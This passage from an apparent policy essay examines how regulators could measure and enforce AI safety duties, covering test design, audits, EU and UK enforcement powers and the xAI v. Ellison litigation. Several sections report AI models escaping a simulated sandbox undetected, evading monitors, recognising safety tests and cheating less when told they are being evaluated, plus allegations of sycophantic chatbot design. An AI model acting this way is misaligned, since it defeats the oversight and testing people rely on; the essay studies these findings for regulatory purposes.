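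Errors of this kind can far exceed a low legal limit on failures. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 1,000 answers and the software judging it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be harmless. Human reviewers can correct these false alarms by reading every flagged answer. To find failures the software missed, they also have to read a sample of the answers it passed.

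The Chinese standard requires a model to pass both a human check and a software check. For training data, 96% of a sample must be acceptable when people read it, and 98% when software does. The standard does not explain the difference, but the drafters presumably expected software to miss some material that a person would catch.

Human judges disagree too, for example about whether a sympathetic reply encourages a suicidal man. The Chinese standard calls for written procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks. A legislature would need similar procedures and a rule for cases where judges disagree.

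### A threshold that someone could apply

A workable limit therefore has to specify the test set, the number of attempts, the tester's skill and who decides whether an output is harmful. For the image generator, a standard might require testing of the finished product by specialists with ordinary user accounts and 40 hours of preparation (all figures here are invented). They would try 1,000 different requests for a nude picture of a real person, up to 100 times each. A picture would count only if two trained reviewers agreed that it did. The generator would pass if no more than five of the 1,000 requests ever produced such a picture. The testers would use photographs of consenting adult volunteers, so that the test itself did not create nude pictures of people without their consent.

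Changing any one of these terms changes how strict the "five in 1,000" limit is. The limit would be lenient with one attempt per request, but perhaps no useful generator could meet it with 10,000.

The standard also has to specify what the percentage is a percentage of. In an AISI experiment, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, had to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. It escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. But it refused to try in 64% of all runs. If those refusals count as safe results, the figure falls to about 16% of all runs. Both figures are correct, but a company would prefer to report the lower one and its regulator would prefer the higher.

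So much detail belongs in a standard that a public body can revise, not in the statute.

### Passing the test without being safe

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turned the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down on the road. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. The company admitted the deception in September 2015.

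The limit was precise and the instruments were accurate, but the test was predictable. From 2017 the EU added a test on real roads, accepting a less exact measure to make cheating harder. Because traffic and weather vary, lawmakers at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

An AI provider can game a test with much less effort by training its model on questions like those in the test. In China, a small industry of agencies coaches companies for the government's exam, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. This coaching can make a model safer, because a model that has practised refusing 20,000 forbidden questions may well refuse new ones too. But if it has learned to refuse only questions phrased the way the examiners phrase them, it may pass the test and still answer forbidden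 questions that users word differently.

American law bans "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's software, and a legislature could ban their AI equivalent. The ban would cover a provider that deliberately built a test detector, but not a model that learned to detect tests during training without anyone at the company intending it.

### Models that recognise a test

Several recent models can detect when they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of an evaluation in its reasoning in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings about Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let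 people oversee AI systems are weakening.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, so these figures alone don't make a test worthless. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during audits and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to correct the model's test score.

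A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

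OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the evaluation was for changed its score significantly, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the score in opposite directions. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with safety.

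Tests can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and nobody can yet say by how much for a given model. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to test in ways that minimise the risk of deception by the model. The Code also requires a safety margin, but this is hard to choose when the error could be five percentage points or fifty. In early 2026 Apollo ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misbehaviour. But according to Anthropic's safety report, quoted by Ivanov, the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

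### Secret tests, monitoring and incident rates

A regulator can keep its test questions secret, change them often and send them from ordinary accounts, which largely prevents the provider from training for them or treating the tester specially. But secrecy is unfair to a provider that fails, because it can't check whether the questions were reasonable. The regulator could address this by publishing each set after using it and writing a new one.

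Secrecy does less to keep the model itself from detecting a test. A flagrantly illegal request in one tidy sentence looks like a test, whatever account it comes from. The remedy is a more realistic test, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and lets the new model write the next reply. The Decoder reports that in trials with GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether particular kinds of error would become more or less common.

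The method suits the case of the 15-year-old with the companion chatbot, since a tester could take six weeks of a similar real conversation and see how the new version continues it. It can't show where the new version would have led her from the first day. It would also have missed much of what happened with Grok, because when the picture-editing function was new, there were no past conversations that used it. The provider owns the conversations, so a regulator would depend on the company it is testing to supply them.

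After launch, a provider can draw a random sample of real conversations and have reviewers count the harmful ones. This measures actual use, which matters because users don't behave like testers. But checking a limit of one in 10,000 still takes tens of thousands of conversations, and reading them intrudes on people who may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Nobody can sample the use of a downloaded open-weight model. Above all, the harm has already happened by the time a reviewer finds it.

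AISI's findings about monitoring are less of a problem for this approach than they sound, because a sexual picture or a message encouraging suicide is itself the harm, and a reviewer can see it without knowing how the model produced it. The findings matter a great deal for agents that could act covertly. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor saw only the model's actions and often failed to recognise an escape. Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

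The incident rate, or the number of confirmed harms per million uses, is the measure closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the easiest to distort. A service with a prominent report button might receive 400 complaints a year, while a more dangerous competitor that hides the button receives 40. Some harms also go unreported because the victim doesn't know about them. A girl may never learn that a classmate has made a nude picture of her. If the law set a maximum number of incidents, providers would have a reason to discourage reports. It would make more sense to require new testing when reports rise, and to add the reported failures to the question bank.

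## How would a regulator decide whether a developer has complied?

A regulator would rely mainly on the company's records, checking them against the regulator's own tests, the safeguards of similar companies and the company's response to earlier reports. A harmful output often starts an investigation but rarely decides the outcome, because most safety-by-design duties require adequate safeguards, not perfect ones. Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has yet decided its case about Grok, so the best evidence of how such cases turn out comes from data protection law, where authorities have enforced equally open-ended duties for years.

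### Who takes up the complaint

Suppose a teacher in Lyon finds that her pupils have used an image generator to make a nude picture of her. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of national body that also takes unsafe appliances off the market.

Whether that authority keeps the case depends on who made the generator. The European Union's 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, if the same company developed both the generator and the general-purpose model underneath it, or if the generator is part of a very large online platform such as X. An app that a three-person company built on someone else's model stays with the national authority. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, which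 then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models themselves, under different articles and with lower fines. Only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about it, so the teacher would have to complain about the finished generator. In Britain, she could tell Ofcom, which doesn't rule on individual complaints but can open an investigation in response to them.

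| Step | AI Office, for a model | AI Office, for a finished system | National authority | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | AI Act, Article 91 | AI Act, Article 75a(3) | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | Online Safety Act, section 100 |
| Test the product | Article 92 | Article 75a(6) | Article 14(4)(j), which allows testers to use a false identity | Section 100, and its own accounts |
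| Enter premises | None in the Act | Article 75a(4) | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Section 107 |
| Order changes | Article 93 | Article 75c(3) | Article 14(4)(g) and (h) | Sections 132 and 133 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for a banned practice | The same | 10% of qualifying revenue or £18 million |

Many national authorities are not ready to use these powers. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. By 17 June 2026, according to a count by artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities that the Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had designated none. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reported that the Commission's own list had eight national contact points in March. In September, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, still described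 member states as setting up their enforcement structures. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a government that misses the deadline. In a country without an authority, nobody can receive the complaint that the teacher has a right to make.

The AI Office is only slightly further along. The powers it gained in August cover banned practices as well as models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the detailed procedural rules for cases about finished systems were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* appeared on 19 November, two weeks before the nudification ban took effect. The Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the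 EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Ofcom has the most experience of the three. It already has investigators at work and has imposed several fines. But its statute is too narrow for it to investigate the illegal images that people make with the stand-alone Grok service.

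### Reading the company's records

An investigator would first ask the provider for its risk assessment, its pre-launch test results, its reasons for rejecting any safeguard, and its log of earlier complaints. The AI Office can make a simple request or a binding one. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be truthful. The AI Office can also order the company to keep data. Ofcom sent binding requests to X the week after it opened its case, and it can fine a company just for ignoring one. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a request.

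Officials would then look for gaps in the risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year, and X had produced three reports under it. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of them mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. The Commission is also examining whether X failed to send it a special risk report, which is required before a platform launches any function with a critical impact on its risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

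A missing assessment is the easiest failure to prove, because officials don't need to decide how good an image filter should be. A regulator can build a whole case on the assessments, as Ofcom does in its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened in October.

It takes more work to show that an assessment covers the right risk but covers it badly. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, such as AI-made videos of public figures recommending an investment (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, which the Commission treats as evidence that Meta failed to learn from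 experience. An official reviewing an image generator could similarly ask whether the assessment mentioned uploaded photographs of real people and, if last year's version did, what changed afterwards.

Even a thorough assessment can accompany a filter that hardly works.

### Trying the product

The authority therefore has to use the generator itself. Ofcom did this in February and March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes the exercise as a behavioural audit, in which researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. National market surveillance authorities can also buy products under a false identity. This power was designed for products such as toys and chargers, but it works just as well for a chatbot subscription.

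The Commission can inspect general-purpose models much more closely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including any access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers typed, so that the provider can't train its model on the test questions. Outside experts can run the tests, but before appointing one, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. Because the field is so small, this could rule out many of the best-qualified people.

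Testing shows how a product behaves now, but the case may concern its earlier behaviour. X said it had changed Grok before Ofcom's audit began, so the audit could test the repaired system but not the one that had caused the scandal. A provider may also have replaced the model altogether by the time officials arrive. The regulator then has to work from old logs, unless the company has kept the earlier version.

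The law could solve much of this by requiring providers to archive every version they release, including its filters and standing instructions. Storage would cost little, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running an archived model would take expensive hardware, but the provider already owns that.

### Competitors and earlier reports

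A test result is more informative when officials can compare it with the results of similar products. Suppose they send the same 1,000 forbidden requests to five image generators, and four of them fulfil between 2 and 6 while the teacher's fulfils 90. The provider would then have to explain the difference. It could have a good explanation, such as that its competitors refuse every picture of a person. Plaintiffs already make similar comparisons. Vergnolle notes that a complaint against xAI, the company behind Grok, alleges that the company failed to install "industry-standard guardrails".

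Comparing a developer with its competitors works badly if the whole industry is careless. The regulator then has to look at published research or at what a company achieved after somebody complained. Comparison also works badly for a product with no close equivalent, which may have been the case for Grok's picture editing inside a social network.

A regulator can learn even more from how the company responded to earlier reports. Suppose the provider's log shows eleven reports in March about one phrase that gets past the filter, and a correction in June. Those reports would establish that the provider could have foreseen the teacher's picture in May. Under the EU ban, the delay could be a breach however good the original filter was.

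Ofcom's case also shows that a company can avoid a finding, at least for now, by fixing a fault quickly. Ofcom's investigators discovered that users who had not proved their age could, in some circumstances, still open pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately, and in October 2026 Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). This protected children sooner and freed investigators to work on the illegal images. It also meant that X paid no penalty, at least for now, for the months in which the fault existed, which gives other companies a reason to wait for a regulator to find their faults.

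### What data protection has settled

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required "appropriate" safeguards since 2018. Article 32 requires them for security, and Article 25 for "data protection by design and by default". Both require companies to consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks, much as the newer AI rules do.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a data breach proves that security was inadequate (case C-340/21). Hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019 and published the personal data of more than six million people. One of those people sued for about €510, arguing in effect that the agency's security must have been inadequate because the hackers got in.

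The court rejected that inference. A breach by outsiders does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, because the regulation requires companies to manage risk, not eliminate it. But the court also held that the agency, not the woman, had to prove that its security was appropriate. National judges must examine the actual measures and the actual risks, and they can't treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient. The agency could avoid paying compensation only by proving that it was in no way responsible. Showing that criminals had done the damage was not enough.

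That division also makes sense for AI, where the outsider who gets a nude picture from a generator resembles the hacker. The British *Edwards* test also puts the burden of proof on the company. However, the EU court based that burden on an accountability rule in data protection law, and the nudification ban has no equally clear rule, so an authority enforcing it probably has to show that the safeguards were inadequate. A legislature that wants the company to carry the burden, as in the Bulgarian case, should write that into the duty.

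The Irish decision is closer to a safety-by-design case, because nobody broke into any system. In April 2021 journalists reported that the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million Facebook users were available online. Facebook had a tool that found a user's friends by matching the numbers in an uploaded address book to accounts. The tool worked as designed, but people it was not built for had uploaded enormous lists of possible numbers and collected the profiles that came back.

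Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the main EU regulator for Meta, examined the tools as they stood between May 2018 and September 2019. Meta had safeguards, including limits on how many numbers an account could look up. In November 2022, the regulator decided that Meta had breached the duty to protect data by design because these safeguards were inadequate for the risk that strangers could identify people by entering random phone numbers. It found a separate breach in the default settings, which let anyone find a user by phone number unless the user changed them. It fined Meta €265 million, reprimanded it and ordered it to make specified changes by a deadline.

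Article 25 does not mention address books or limits on look-ups. The regulator could still apply it by asking what the feature allowed, who would want to misuse it and what would stop them. Meta had fixed the flaw in 2019, long before the inquiry began, but this did not excuse the earlier design. The regulator's questions apply directly to Grok's picture editing.

The Irish reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A regulator can work out from a look-up tool's design how many numbers a stranger could try in a day, but it would need tests to find out how often a generator's refusals fail, because nobody can tell that from the design.

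### Is one harmful output a breach?

Under most of these laws, a regulator would judge the company's safeguards, as the court did in C-340/21. Minnesota's nudification law is the main exception.

A single forbidden picture is stronger evidence of poor safeguards when an official obtains it in a test than when a victim reports it. Suppose users send each of two generators a million forbidden requests a year. The well-protected one fulfils one in 100,000, producing ten pictures, while the badly protected one fulfils one in 100, producing 10,000. Either service will probably produce a victim who complains, so the teacher's complaint hardly helps the authority tell them apart. But an official who opens an ordinary account and types one forbidden request is a thousand times more likely to get the picture from the badly protected generator.

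A single output can be enough to show a breach when it reveals a more general failure. It may show that the provider had no filter on one of its functions, or that a trick reported last month still works. The breach is then the missing filter or correction, and the output is evidence of it. A regulator would also be right to open a case after a single very grave output, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, because the adequate level of protection against such outputs is much higher.

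This is unsatisfying for the teacher, because the authority may conclude that the provider did everything it reasonably could even though the picture of her still exists. She would then have to rely on the criminal law against whoever made the picture, or on a law that compensates victims without proof of fault.

### Judging without hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was easy to foresee. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people beforehand whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Others got the same information but also learned that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

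An AI regulator will constantly face hindsight bias, because a successful jailbreak looks obvious once somebody has posted it. Telling officials to ignore what they know probably won't help much, but procedure can help more.

The authority can fix a date, such as the day before the pupils made the picture, and consider only what the provider knew or could have found out by then. Reliably dated documents are essential for this. They help careful companies most, because a provider that considered a risk, tested for it and explained in writing why it chose one filter over another has a defence that nobody can construct afterwards. When Britain's Information Commissioner fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 over an attack on its customers' data, it pointed to precautions available at the time, such as requiring a second proof of identity for log-ins. Some were already in software the airline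 used.

If a public body kept a dated library of known jailbreaks, it could test an archived version of the model using only the methods in circulation before the incident. A failure would then show that the provider had missed a known jailbreak, and a new method used in the incident would not count against the provider. The regulator could also give the pre-launch files of the provider and its competitors to reviewers who don't know what happened, and ask them which safeguards look inadequate.

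The simplest protection against hindsight bias is to inspect some companies before anything goes wrong, when an official reading a risk assessment cannot be influenced by the outcome. Such inspections also cover companies with inadequate safeguards that have avoided harm only by luck.

The test has to cover risks that a reasonable search would have found, as well as those the provider knew about. Otherwise, companies would benefit from not looking. In Grok's case, an employee testing it with a photograph would probably have found the risk within ten minutes.

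### Safety cases, audits and incident reports

A provider could organise its defence as a safety case, with evidence for each claim it makes about safety. Britain required these for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to convince the regulator that it has controlled the major hazards, rather than show that it has every item on a list of equipment.

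For the image generator, the main claim might be that users cannot repeatedly obtain nude pictures of real people who have not consented. The provider would support this with more specific claims that the training data contained few nude images, that the model refuses most such requests, that a filter catches most of the pictures that get through, and that staff correct reported gaps within a day. Each claim needs evidence, and the provider should also state what would invalidate the argument, such as a new editing function.

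Writing the safety argument out makes its weak point easier to find. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one forbidden request in 100 and the filter misses one forbidden picture in 100. The provider multiplies these rates and claims one failure in 10,000. That is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently, and a request that disguises a nude picture as a medical illustration may well get past both. If the filter misses half of the forbidden pictures the model produces, the true rate is one in 200. An official who reads the written argument can spot the assumption of independence and ask for a test of both safeguards together.

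In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied safety cases to advanced AI. They distinguish arguments that a system is unable to do serious harm from arguments that outside controls would stop it. The publisher of an open-weight model can argue only that the model would be unable to do serious harm, even after modest retraining.

Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had made many errors and missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A regulator that accepts safety cases therefore needs staff who try to refute them.

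Outside audits help if the auditor is independent. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have one every year, and Illinois will require them of large frontier developers from 2028. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment, published in 2013, with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and the auditors reported many illegal emissions as just within the limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

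This is strong evidence that companies should not choose their own auditors. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pollution auditor has an agreed instrument and an agreed limit, but the vaguer standards for AI probably give a friendly auditor more room to favour the company. Ofcom already has a power close to the Gujarat arrangement, since section 104 of the Online Safety Act lets it appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service at the company's expense.

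Regulators can use incident reports to decide what to investigate, but the reporting duties have large gaps. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. An ordinary image generator is usually neither, so nobody has to report the teacher's picture. A company that releases an open-weight model may never hear of an incident involving it. A company that does hear of one has to decide whether its own product caused it, and reporting it may lead to an investigation.

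A partial answer comes from aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to use a company's own prompt report as grounds for a fine, provided the company had reasonable safeguards and corrected the fault.

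### The order or the fine

An authority that believes it has found a breach must show the company its reasoning before making a final decision. In a case about a general-purpose model, the company can see the documents supporting the accusation and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Ofcom issues a provisional notice and must consider the company's response before it decides.

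The case may also end in a deal. Under the new Article 75b, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the company breaks them. X's dealings with Ofcom over a different problem suggest some caution, because a company can keep its commitments without resolving the regulator's concerns. In May 2026 X committed to reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. It met the agreed targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled such content.

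If there is no deal, the authority can order changes. An order can name safeguards that the general duty leaves out, but only for one company at a particular time. In its findings against Meta, the Commission suggests checking advertisers' identities and exchanging warning signals with banks, though the Digital Services Act requires only "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. In the teacher's case, an order could require a filter on uploaded photographs by a certain date.

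A company that ignores an order about a finished system faces daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is €5 million a day. In urgent cases about models, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Ofcom must apply to a court to have a service blocked, and it expects to do so rarely because blocking affects freedom of expression.

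Final decisions take much longer. The Commission opened its case on Meta's advertisements in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings 31 months later. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X over misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches, followed a two-year investigation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. The AI Act allows five years for imposing a fine, and in cases about models each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A provider may have replaced its model many times before a fine is imposed.

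### Where the first AI cases stand

Ofcom contacted X about the Grok images on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. In February, Ofcom (2026) wrote that such investigations typically take months. Almost eleven months after opening this one, it has issued no provisional decision. Since October it has focused on illegal content, including whether X properly assessed the risk of intimate images and child abuse material and took proportionate measures against them. It promised another update before the end of the year.

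The Commission opened its case on 26 January. It rests on the Digital Services Act and so concerns X's duties as a platform, because the nudification ban did not yet exist and does not apply to events before 2 December. The case was still pending when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She sees it as a test of whether the Commission will enforce the law at all, since nobody seriously disputes that child abuse images are illegal. She also reports that Grok's safety team is said to have had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If the Commission can confirm the size of the team, that may be more persuasive evidence than any failure rate.

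In the United States, courts will have to make many of the decisions about compliance. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Kansas, filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it can reinforce delusions and encourage users to harm themselves (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

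The suits rely on consumer protection laws and allege, in part, that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. A court can judge that claim more easily than whether a guardrail was adequate, because it can compare what the company told the public with what its documents show it knew. The remedies would be harder to decide. The states want judges to order changes to ChatGPT, and some want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment.

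## How vague or strict can a duty be before courts refuse to enforce it?

Courts accept fairly vague duties in laws that regulate businesses, and strict liability in laws about dangerous products. They tolerate either much less when a law restricts speech, and many of the outputs that a safety-by-design duty has to prevent are words and pictures.

Courts can refuse to enforce a law that doesn't give fair notice of what it requires. In the United States, a law is "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it against anyone they like. The EU principle of legal certainty similarly requires clear rules with predictable effects. Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, judges can strike down an "overbroad" law, one that forbids a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the speech it targets. They are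 also suspicious of laws that punish people for speech even if they were not at fault.

Minnesota's nudification ban, which allows companies no failures, is testing the second limit, because xAI has asked the federal courts to strike it down.

### X.AI v. Ellison

The governor signed the ban on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. xAI sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the ban was due to take effect. On 29 July it asked for an emergency order to stop enforcement. According to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later because xAI's delay suggested that the harm was not immediate.

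xAI also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the ban until the case ended. For this a company has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which usually means harm that money can't make good later. The court also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest.

Frank refused the injunction on 4 September, writing that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner (quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). By contrast, opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban, sued in May and June and had a decision by the end of July. Frank also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. He called the constitutional issues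 complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months.

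Neither court has decided whether the ban is constitutional. Frank didn't discuss xAI's chances of winning. Appeals judges normally consider those chances before suspending a law, so the October order may be a sign they see some merit in xAI's case, but nobody can tell which argument persuaded them. The appeal was still pending in early November.

### How much lawful expression the ban covers

xAI is attacking the whole law, not one use of it, which lawyers call a facial challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed how hard such challenges are to win. Judges have to compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, and strike it down only if the unconstitutional ones are substantial in comparison.

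xAI accepts that Minnesota may act against fake nude pictures of people who haven't consented. It objects to what else the ban covers, including pictures without nudity, satire, journalism, medical images and pictures of consenting adults. The libertarian magazine Reason agrees. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI for a picture of themselves in a bikini. The US Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but argued that the ban reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

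The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered these objections in August in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On swimwear, it argues that the harm is showing a part of the body that the person chose not to show in that picture. A competitive swimmer in a Speedo chose to show his body, while a fully dressed man whom AI puts into a Speedo did not. This argument is coherent for the dressed man, but not for someone who asked for the picture of themselves.

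On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but that doesn't help a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery. On satire, it says the ban excludes parody altogether because it covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. As a fallback, it argues that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician can still make one in a conventional photo editor.

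Minnesota has a stronger argument on proportion. xAI told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, but it gave no figures for the lawful pictures that the ban would prevent. If 950 of every 1,000 pictures the ban covers showed children or adults who didn't consent, and the other 50 were consensual or satirical, a facial challenge would probably fail. But if "intimate part" includes an inner thigh in any ordinary swimwear picture, the ban might also cover another 2,000 pictures that people made of themselves, and the lawful pictures would outnumber the rest. The case may therefore depend on what "intimate part" means, and Minnesota suggests that the federal court ask the state's supreme court if the meaning is unclear.

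The parties also disagree about whether the ban regulates speech. Minnesota says it regulates conduct, because it restricts which features a tool may have. Borrowing a comparison from a copyright case, the state argues that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not expression, even if the burglar wants to read the books. The comparison seems strained, since the ban identifies the forbidden feature by what the resulting picture shows.

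Courts examine a ban more closely if it is based on the content of speech. A content-neutral ban must serve a substantial public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A content-based ban must be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

Under the stricter test, xAI can point to laws that punish users or make platforms remove pictures. Minnesota replies that these laws don't stop the pictures from being made, that they only work once somebody has found the picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. xAI also argues that making a picture is different from sharing it, while Minnesota says the person in the picture is harmed as soon as it is made. Three women told legislators about a trusted friend who made sexual pictures of them and dozens of others. One was afraid to leave her house for weeks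 and still doesn't know where the pictures are.

Every safety-by-design duty that covers expressive outputs depends partly on whether creating the output does harm even if no one shares it. If only sharing an image did harm, removal laws might be enough, and a court could reject a duty to prevent its creation as an unnecessary restriction.

### Liability without fault

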